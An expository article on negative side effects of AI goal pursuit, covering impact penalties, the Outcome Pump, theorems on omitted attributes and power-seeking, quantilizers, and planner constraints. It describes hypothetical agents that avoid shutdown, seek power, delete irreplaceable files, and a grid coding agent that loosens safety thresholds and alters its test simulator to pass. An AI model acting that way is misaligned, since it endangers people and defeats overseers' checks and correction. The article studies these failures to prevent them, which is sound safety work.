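# Side effects of goal pursuit: efficiency-maximising agents, plan-screening agents and impact measures

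## Two agents with the same task

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that chooses actions to reach a goal. Its actions nearly always also change things that are not part of the goal. A robot carrying a box across an office may scratch the furniture, and a program removing a computer virus may delete files it did not need to. Researchers call such a change a side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding harmful side effects among five practical research problems, and a small technical literature on the subject has developed since.

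A robot has to cross a room. It earns 50 points for reaching a spot on the far side and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route takes four steps, but the robot will knock over a vase on the way. A detour takes six steps, and the robot touches nothing. The direct route therefore earns 50 − 4 = 46 points, and the detour earns 50 − 6 = 44.

An efficiency-maximising agent picks the plan with the best score on its stated goal and costs, and gives no weight to anything else. It compares 46 with 44 and walks through the vase to gain two points. This choice is correct by its own scoring, which leaves out the vase and would give the same totals if the vase were worth a million dollars. Amodei and colleagues warn that such an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

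A plan-screening agent does the same arithmetic, but it also predicts what the room will look like after each plan, including the parts that earn no points. It compares that prediction with a reference, such as the room as it would have been had the robot stayed put, and measures the difference. Based on that difference, it may reject the direct route, lower its score until the detour ranks higher, or ask the owner about the vase. The detour earns two fewer points than the direct route.

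Agents of the first type are easy to produce. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid world in which a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box sideways and can still push it back. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracts a further 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) ran a simple learning agent in this world with no penalty for side effects, and it took the short path.

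Language models behave similarly when the score is their only feedback. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested two of them in a version of the box world where the direct route earns a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, and the detour earns 43 on both. Models that reflected on the visible score between attempts settled on the direct route and produced the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction." Models that also received an unexplained warning after each dangerous step found the detour in the median run. Gallego used only three random seeds, and nothing in the instructions hinted that the box was worth protecting. The result may therefore not carry over to real vases, which language models know a good deal about.

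### States, rewards and values

Most work on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The terms are easy to learn through the robot example.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the square the robot stands on and whether the vase is whole. The description has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future, a requirement called the Markov property. If the designer leaves the vase out of the state, no later calculation can take it into account. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as a step forward. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, here −1 for moving and +50 on arrival. The *discount*,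 written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for every step it has to wait for it. States, actions, transition function, reward and discount together make up a *Markov decision process*.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state it might encounter. Search researchers call this a contingency plan, according to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For the robot in the room, "plan" and "policy" can be used interchangeably.

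The sum of the rewards along the way is the return. The *value function* gives, for each state, the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. A *Q-value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and follows the policy from then on. With γ = 1, later rewards count as much as immediate ones. If the robot takes the best available route after its first step, stepping towards the vase has a Q-value of 46 and starting the detour has a Q-value of 44. An efficiency-maximising agent decides what to do solely by taking the action with the highest Q-value for the best policy at every step.

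Discounting increases the direct route's advantage because the detour earns the 50 points two steps later. With γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth about 44.6 and the detour about 41.7, so the gap grows from 2 to nearly 3.

The last term is the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A robot that only chose the no-op would never break a vase, but it would never cross the room either. Leike and colleagues end their episodes after at most 100 steps, so a motionless robot losing a point for each idle step would finish on −100. The no-op is mainly useful as a point of comparison, for asking what would have happened without the agent. The answer is clear in a grid, but doing nothing is much harder to define in the real world, as Krakovna remarked on the podcast AXRP (2021).

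### The vase and the eggs

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. In Krakovna's examples, a robot that breaks a vase by bumping into it causes a side effect because it could have gone around, while a cooking robot that breaks eggs for an omelette does not.

Both changes are permanent, and an agent left to itself would make both. But the first robot can reach the far side of the room without breaking the vase by taking two more steps, while no cook can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Whether a change is a side effect therefore depends on the other ways of reaching the same goal, so one cannot tell by inspecting the damage.

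Taken literally, the objective in the usual version of the example requires the agent to break the vase. Krakovna and colleagues, for instance, tell the agent to get from A to B "as quickly as possible", and the quickest route runs straight through the vase. The example only works if the goal is to be at B and speed is something the agent may trade against other things. The robot's scoring separates the two by giving it 50 points for reaching B and −1 for each step.

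*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses the term more broadly, for any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, so some side effects can be unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, a self-driving car will splash somebody whichever road it takes. On the narrower definition, that splash is not a side effect, because the trip required it. The narrower definition suits an agent that compares several routes to one goal. When every route does the same harm, comparing them cannot settle whether the trip is worth making, so someone has to decide that separately.

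### Unforeseen and disregarded effects

People often call side effects "unintended" both when the agent fails to predict them and when it predicts them but gives them no weight. The difference matters a great deal for what a screen can do.

Saisubramanian and colleagues collect cases of failed prediction. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and latched onto it. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. The cars' objective was fine, but they had not been programmed with the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. The developers later added it.

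Breaking the vase is one of the disregarded effects. The robot may know exactly where the vase stands and what will happen to it. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls this "effect indifference" and studies it in SafeLife, a test world in which an agent builds patterns of living cells on a grid that already has other patterns. The agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for destroying the older patterns, but they sometimes block its path, which gives it a reason to clear them.

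*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test for distinguishing intended effects from disregarded ones. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he got the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

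The test gives the same result for the robot. If the detour were also guaranteed to break the vase, it would still be worth 44 and the straight route 46. The robot would still go straight ahead, so breaking the vase was not part of its reason for acting. If standing still for four steps were guaranteed to put the robot on its target, that would also be worth 46, and the robot would have no reason to walk, so it intended to reach the target. The test depends on what the agent believes, so a robot whose map shows no vase cannot intend anything about the vase.

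None of this excuses the robot or Bob. Criminal law uses the term oblique intent for cases where a person did not aim at a result but knew it was virtually certain, which Ashton (2021) discusses in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance but does not want to kill the passengers. English courts have sometimes accepted oblique intent as sufficient for murder. Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a by-product of something else than by aiming at it.

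The two kinds of effect need different fixes. If the agent disregards an effect, the designer has to change what the agent takes into account. If the agent does not foresee the effect, that change achieves nothing until the agent has a better model of the world, because a screen can act only on effects that somebody or something has predicted. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call the ability to predict consequences "fundamental to minimizing side effects". But prediction alone is not enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot can observe the scratch it has just made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable.

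A model-free learner, as Ashton notes, may never explicitly predict the effects of its actions. It learns its Q-values directly from the rewards it experiences, so a crossing robot built this way would have the values 46 and 44 but no forecast of a broken vase. The prediction would have to come from outside the agent. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a simple Q-value learner and worked out what would have happened after a no-op from a perfect model of the grid, which is rarely available in other environments.

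### A price on change

The obvious way to fix the robot is to subtract, say, 10 points for a broken vase, but this protects only vases. The designer has to think of each fragile thing in advance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual practice of patching the reward one bad behaviour at a time as tedious and says it misses whatever the designer did not foresee. But the agent may find it quite easy to predict effects that the designer never thought of. Impact measures, formulas that score how much an action or plan changes the world, are meant for those cases. The designer penalises change in general and leaves the agent to find out which changes its plans would cause.

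Krakovna and colleagues write the reward for each step in their 2018 paper as

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁ ; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, *r*, is the ordinary task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The action leads to state *s*ₜ₊₁, which the agent compares with the *baseline* state, *s*′ₜ₊₁. The *deviation measure*, *d*, quantifies the difference between the two states. The *penalty weight*, *β*, sets how many points of task reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

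For the robot, let the baseline be the room as it would be had the robot done nothing, and let *d* be 1 on the step that breaks the vase and 0 on every other step. This *d* is a toy, since it has the vase written into it and a general measure would not. With *β* = 5 the choice flips:

| Plan | Steps | Task return | Vase | Return after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 46 | broken | 41 |
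| Detour | 6 | 44 | whole | 44 |

With *β* = 1 the direct route would still win, by 45 to 44, and the vase would still break.

The penalty also applies to using eggs. If an omelette earns 50 points and takes three eggs, each counting as one unit of deviation at five points per unit, the cooking robot scores 50 − 15 = 35. It would score zero for leaving the kitchen alone, so it cooks. The formula penalises necessary and unnecessary changes alike, and the agent makes the necessary ones only because the reward for the task exceeds the penalty. A flat prohibition would be cruder, since, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, an agent forbidden ever to make its starting state unreachable could not make an omelette at any reward.

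Lindner and colleagues write the formula with *λ* instead of *β* and find that most proposals in the literature combine a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight in this way. A designer can change any one of the three without changing the other two, so it is possible to trace a bad behaviour to the part that produced it.

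## Why the most efficient plan causes damage

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, they will see the coin come up heads. The user can also give each outcome a different chance of a reset, which makes some outcomes more likely without guaranteeing them. The device has no mind, so it is neither kind nor malicious.

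In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The device does not take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air, quickly increasing its distance from the centre. Pressing the device's Emergency Regret Button almost always resets time, but a burning beam crushes the user before they press it.

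The user could ban explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which still meets the user's conditions because she is outside the building and nothing has exploded.

According to Yudkowsky, "Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe request because people never consider the plans they would find horrifying. A neighbour might help or pretend not to hear, but would not think of blowing up the house. The device uses only the distance measure. Adding prohibitions one at a time would turn the request into a giant table of the user's judgements about every possible course of events. The user wants the mother alive, unburnt and not traumatised, and would trade the family dog's life for hers but not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish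 would have to include an entire human morality to be safe.

In May 2024 he added a note to the post, saying that people were wrongly citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the post is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That length matters for the goals a designer has to give a machine. A machine whose only goal was distance could predict that the user would hate the explosion and still cause it, just as the robot in the room may know all about the vase. Whether language models act on what they know about human wishes is a separate, empirical question.

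Adding detail to the score helps only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract. Contracts are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down every contingency at a reasonable cost, some terms cost too much to enforce, and the parties often expect to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think perfect reward specification is routinely impossible for similar reasons, and that researchers should design for a permanent gap between what the machine pursues and what people want.

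### How indifference turns into damage

Amodei and colleagues argue that a designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box has implicitly given everything else in the room a value of zero. The designer wanted something closer to moving the box subject to common-sense constraints.

The damage comes from the search for the best plan, not from indifference alone. A robot that gives the vase no weight has no more reason to break it than to spare it. But several plans usually reach the goal, and they differ in how they affect the rest of the room. Sparing something tends to take time, energy, money or space, and the score counts at least some of these. A careless plan therefore often scores a little higher than the careful version of the same plan, and an efficiency-maximising agent then picks it, however small the margin.

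An efficient plan is especially likely to use up safety margins that its objective omits, because they limit performance every day but are rarely needed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and triggers a protective shutdown. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

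Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average. People have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things much worse than much better. This argument is convincing for an office or a power grid but less so for a rubbish tip, where a random change might well be an improvement. They also point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everybody likes. Change to the environment is a stand-in for what ultimately matters, which is harm to other people's interests, or what economists call a negative externality.

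### What happens to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the argument into a theorem. It describes the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about and would always like more of. Resources are limited, so past a certain point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a score that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The robot then gradually changes the world to push the score towards the highest value it can reach.

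If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the score will be at its floor. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute ended up above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes. This would increase the score, so the robot would not have stopped there.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score.

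Some numbers make the result easier to follow. Let revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, with a floor of 0. The squares then add up to exactly 100. Suppose the system raises the first pair evenly and takes the resources evenly from the second pair:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
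| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value climbs from 16 to 20 and then drops below 16. The designers would therefore see no warning in early results, because raising the incomplete score also raises the true value at first.

An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. For any level of loss, there is a floor low enough to guarantee that the robot will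 eventually exceed that loss, whatever search method it uses. A broken vase cannot get much worse, but the health of the people in a building can fall much further.

The theorem assumes that every attribute competes with every other and that the robot raises its score as high as possible. The crossing robot fits these assumptions less well. A second vase on the windowsill is not in its way, so breaking it would not help the robot cross, and once the robot has crossed by the shortest route, it cannot raise its score further. The theorem applies better to a recommender that runs for years and can always raise its score a little more.

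Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that requiring the robot to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values would prevent the loss, because every gain in the score would then be a real gain. In the recommender example, this restriction is safe, but the robot can't raise the score at all, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement already add up to the most the remaining resources allow. The restriction is also hard to apply, because the robot has to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see early work on impact measures as an attempt to do this.

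Another remedy is to let the person replace the score at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot can do anything between checks, the person gets the best guaranteed result by switching it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a robot that lowers omitted attributes no more than raising the score requires. The person should then score the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement add about 0.5 per unit, while diversity and well-being add about 0.07. The designers' score was therefore right at first, but it stopped being right midway, where all four attributes add the same amount. A person who checked often enough would have stopped the system at 20.

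Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each check, the person scores only the attributes that give the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the robot holds all the others constant. Under some further assumptions about the shape of the value and resource functions, the world then converges on the best possible state. But the person has to react faster than the robot changes the world, and the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its score.

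Marklund and colleagues give a lower bound on the information a designer would need to make a fixed score safe without such checks. It is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the designer has to list. The designer has to list several because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. If about one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, identifying one takes about 10 bits. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the list needs about a thousand entries, or 10,000 bits in total. For the grid agent, an outcome is a long record of everything that happens to the software, so the total becomes prohibitive.

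The proof makes the very strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same value, but the values of different groups remain unrelated. Real preferences have far more structure. Someone who objects to one explosion will object to most others, so a designer should need much less information than the bound suggests, though the theorem does not show how much less.

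### Resources and control

Some of the things a score leaves out are useful for almost any goal. An agent can usually do better, whatever its goal, if it has more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals will therefore pursue the same intermediate aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012. In an example that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an agent given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment because more computers would help.

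Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a precise version for Markov decision processes. Suppose an agent can go left and shut down for good, or go right and pick one of two rooms to stay in forever. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes wherever the 3 is, so it goes left in two of the six arrangements and right in the other four.

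Turner and colleagues count in the same way in general. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Optimal policies "tend" to take one action over another if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. The power of a state *s* is the average, over a range of reward functions, of what an agent starting there could achieve:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

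Here *V*\* is the value of the best policy and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

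The main theorems show, roughly, that if one action keeps open all the options that another does, under different labels, the first tends to be optimal and to lead to more power. They also show that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid ending up in any single permanent state, including shutdown. The original guarantee covers at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the original paper's toy environment. The tendency grows stronger with more options. With a hundred rooms on the right of the fork and a different reward in each end state, shutdown would be best in only one in 101 arrangements.

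These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes. Learned policies are rarely optimal, though a chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

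Designers do not pick rewards by shuffling them either, so a tendency that holds across most shuffled rewards may not hold for the one they pick. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The crossing robot breaks it anyway, because its plan depends only on its own reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point against the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem optimal policies tend to go there. Either real agents would do the same, which gives designers an easy way to contain them, or they would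 recognise that Dreamland is effectively a larger shutdown state, in which case counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

Thorstad also argues that agents will not necessarily take power just because it would help them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. This is a good argument about agents that value several things, but it does not apply to an efficiency-maximising agent. Even that agent, however, takes only the power that raises its score. A robot that can earn at most 46 points for crossing a room would not score higher by taking a bank's money. The danger is greater with open-ended goals, where more resources always bring a better result.

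### Ordinary rescues and strange ones

Some readers of the Outcome Pump story object that firefighters carry people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. The device reruns events until the result meets the user's condition, rather than searching for the best possible history, so a common way of meeting the condition should turn up long before a rare one.

After all the resets, an outcome's probability is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of not triggering a reset. Suppose an ordinary rescue has a probability of 1 in 10 and triggers a reset 99% of the time, while an explosion that throws the mother clear has a probability of 1 in a million and never triggers one. The rescue then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the explosion has a weight of 0.000001. The rescue is still a thousand times more likely, even though the settings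 strongly favour the explosion.

The answer changes if the user demands that the mother be a hundred metres away within five seconds. No firefighter can manage that, so only histories in which something strange happens can avoid a reset. The answer may also change if nobody was going to reach her in time, because it depends on the probabilities for this particular fire, not on how often rescues succeed in general. Yudkowsky does not say how steeply the chance of a reset falls with distance, so we can't tell which case applies. His claim that no wish is safe with such a device is too strong, since modest wishes with common solutions would usually turn out fine.

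But the objection does not show that the efficiency-maximising agent is safe, because that agent ignores how common a plan is. If the explosion scores one point more than the rescue, the agent picks the explosion, even at odds of a billion to one. It avoids the explosion only if it fails to think of it, which becomes less likely as the agent gets better at searching. An agent that draws ten plans at random from the ordinary range will almost never come across a one-in-a-million plan, but one that draws ten million has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, random behaviour is safe for a similar reason, and catastrophe takes "extraordinary competence".

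### Quantilizers

If common plans are mostly safe, an agent could pick a good plan from among the common ones. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. The designer needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people do when given the same task. The agent ranks these actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each is. With *q* = 1, it imitates people. As *q* shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser restricted to things people sometimes do.

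This limits the harm even if nobody can say what the harm would be. Let *p*(*a*) be the ordinary probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its cost to the world, which nobody has to know but which must never be negative. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it ordinarily is. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

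expected cost = Σ *π*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*) / *q*) · *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) · ordinary expected cost

where *π*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. If one ordinary rescue attempt in a million causes an explosion, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% causes one in at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. A maximiser that prefers the explosion causes one every time.

The crossing robot shows how the bound behaves at its worst. Suppose that out of a thousand people who cross the room, five break the vase, and that these five are also the fastest:

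| *q* | Crossings to pick from | Of these, vase broken | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

In every row the chance is exactly the ordinary 0.5% divided by *q*, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the harm that plans cause. Lowering *q* makes the typical crossing faster but weakens the guarantee, which disappears when *q* reaches 0.5%.

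Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise an agent for moving away from a base policy chosen without knowledge of the environment. If the best available base policies are not all equally good, some combination of score and optimisation strength will do better than the base policy alone, however little information about people's preferences the designer can supply. The theorem does not specify which score or strength to use. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning.

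The quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the harm that ordinary actions cause. If people often cause harm at a task, or if the designer's data on them are poor, even a small multiple may be too much. The bound also covers only one choice at a time. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a particular sequence of *n* steps up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as it ordinarily is. For *q* = 10% and six steps, that is a factor of a million. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the designer needs to know how people carry out whole plans.

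The derivation also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. But ten thousand agents emptying savings accounts on the same morning could bring down the bank, even though it is ordinary for one customer to do so. A quantilizer is of little use for tasks that people cannot do, since none of the actions it picks from will succeed. It also cannot tell a crossing that breaks the vase from one that does not. At *q* = 10% it may break ten times as many vases as people do, even when an equally fast crossing would have spared them.

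## Screening by what people are known to mind

An agent needs some information about which changes people mind before it can tell a crossing that breaks the vase from one that does not. Designers can write this information down, or the agent can ask its user or infer it from how people have left the world. If one of these methods worked well enough, a general measure of change might be unnecessary. Krakovna (2019), in *Measuring side effects*, listed this as an open question in the field.

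### Conditions that designers write

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, took up the problem two decades before Amodei and colleagues. In one scenario, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific papers, without backing them up. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which in his stories takes priority over human orders.

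Weld and Etzioni's agent is a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. They considered giving it a numerical score for every state of the world, but it would then have to look for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Instead, the agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and respects certain conditions.

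The stricter type of condition is called *dont-disturb*. To protect files that have no backup, the designer writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any file. In words, every file must either be on the backup tape or still exist. Let *W*₀ be the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the plan's *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if

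*C* is true in *W*₀ ⇒ *C* is true in *W*ⱼ, for every step *j*

The test applies to each file separately and counts only new violations against the agent. If a condition protects a user's files from being readable by others and one file is already readable, the agent may leave it that way. A set of such conditions can therefore always be satisfied, since an agent that does nothing violates none of them.

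The planner works backwards from the goal, finding an action that achieves it and then adding actions that make the first one possible. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition to work out when the effect would violate it. If it finds a possible violation, it chooses from four repairs. The table shows these repairs applied to deleting a file called paper.tex and to a robot about to walk through a vase, assuming the condition dont-disturb(whole(*v*)) for every vase *v*.

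| Repair | What the planner does | Deleting paper.tex | Walking through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Keeps the action because its effect was already true at the start | Impossible, because the file exists | Impossible, because the vase is whole |
| Confront | Removes the circumstance that makes the action harmful | Impossible, because deletion always removes the file | Moves the vase aside first |
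| Evade | Makes another part of the condition true | Copies the file to tape first | Impossible, because the condition has only one part |
| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another | Frees disk space some other way | Takes the detour |

If no repair leads to an acceptable plan, the agent turns down the user's request. The check is fast, since its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the conditions. The overall search may become faster or slower, because each rejected plan leaves fewer to consider but may force the planner to look much further for one that works.

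Weld and Etzioni have a weaker condition, *restore*, for changes that are acceptable as long as they are temporary. The agent only has to satisfy it at the end. With restore(compressed(*f*)), an agent looking for an old message may uncompress the mail files, but it should compress them again afterwards. The user's order takes priority over restore conditions, so the agent will leave a file uncompressed if the task requires it.

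The agent first plans how to reach the goal and then adds the tidying. Tidying can itself make a mess, for example when wiping crumbs off a counter dirties the floor, so the planner has to check the tidying actions too. The two-stage method can also fail even when a tidy solution exists. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may pick the messy one in the first stage and find out too late that it cannot clean up. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions in kitchens and file systems are easy to reverse.

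Neither condition works for making an omelette. A ban on breaking eggs would rule it out, and a requirement to restore the eggs afterwards could not be met. Weld and Etzioni say the question is how many eggs to break, and they suggest a third condition requiring the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan, which their approach was designed to avoid.

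### The frame problem

A designer who wants a program to predict the result of moving a block has to describe what the move changes. Strictly speaking, the designer also has to state that the block keeps its colour, that the other blocks stay where they are, and so on without end. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem.

Planners usually get around it by assuming that an action changes only what its description lists, so the description must be complete. Weld and Etzioni note that if a robot moves block A from block B to block C, the description must say that nothing is on top of B any more, even though this follows from the rest. If the designer leaves out that deleting a file breaks a program that reads it, the planner will not detect the damage, however carefully somebody has written the dont-disturb conditions.

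In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that rewards, too, may leave out what should stay the same. Lindner and colleagues accordingly split a reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its surroundings. They expect more mistakes in the second part because it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task, whereas a designer will naturally think about the task itself, such as crossing a room.

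A dont-disturb condition makes the second part shorter. One line protects every file on the disk, including files that do not exist yet, but the designer still has to think of protecting files. The planner therefore depends on both the list of effects and the list of conditions. It cannot foresee damage from an effect that is not listed, and it disregards any damage it does foresee if no condition covers it.

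Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that only the agent changes the world, and that the outcome of every action is certain. They say the most important open problem is relaxing the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Asking the user

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reverse the default by letting their agent change something only if it knows that the user permits it. The agent describes the world by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It may change *free* features, such as its own position, and must never change *locked* ones. The rest are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says it may change them.

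In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. The next-fastest routes require opening a door and moving one of two boxes, which might contain something fragile. A slower route goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door. The robot could also disturb a third box and another door, but it never needs to.

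Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It starts by finding the best plan as if it were free to change every unknown feature, which gives the carpet route. It then locks the carpet, ruling out every state in which the carpet has changed, and plans again. The new route goes through the door and moves the first box. The robot keeps locking combinations of the features that its plans have changed, finding the best plan each time, until no new features turn up. The carpet, the door and two boxes turn out to be worth asking about. These four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot has to compute a plan for only five.

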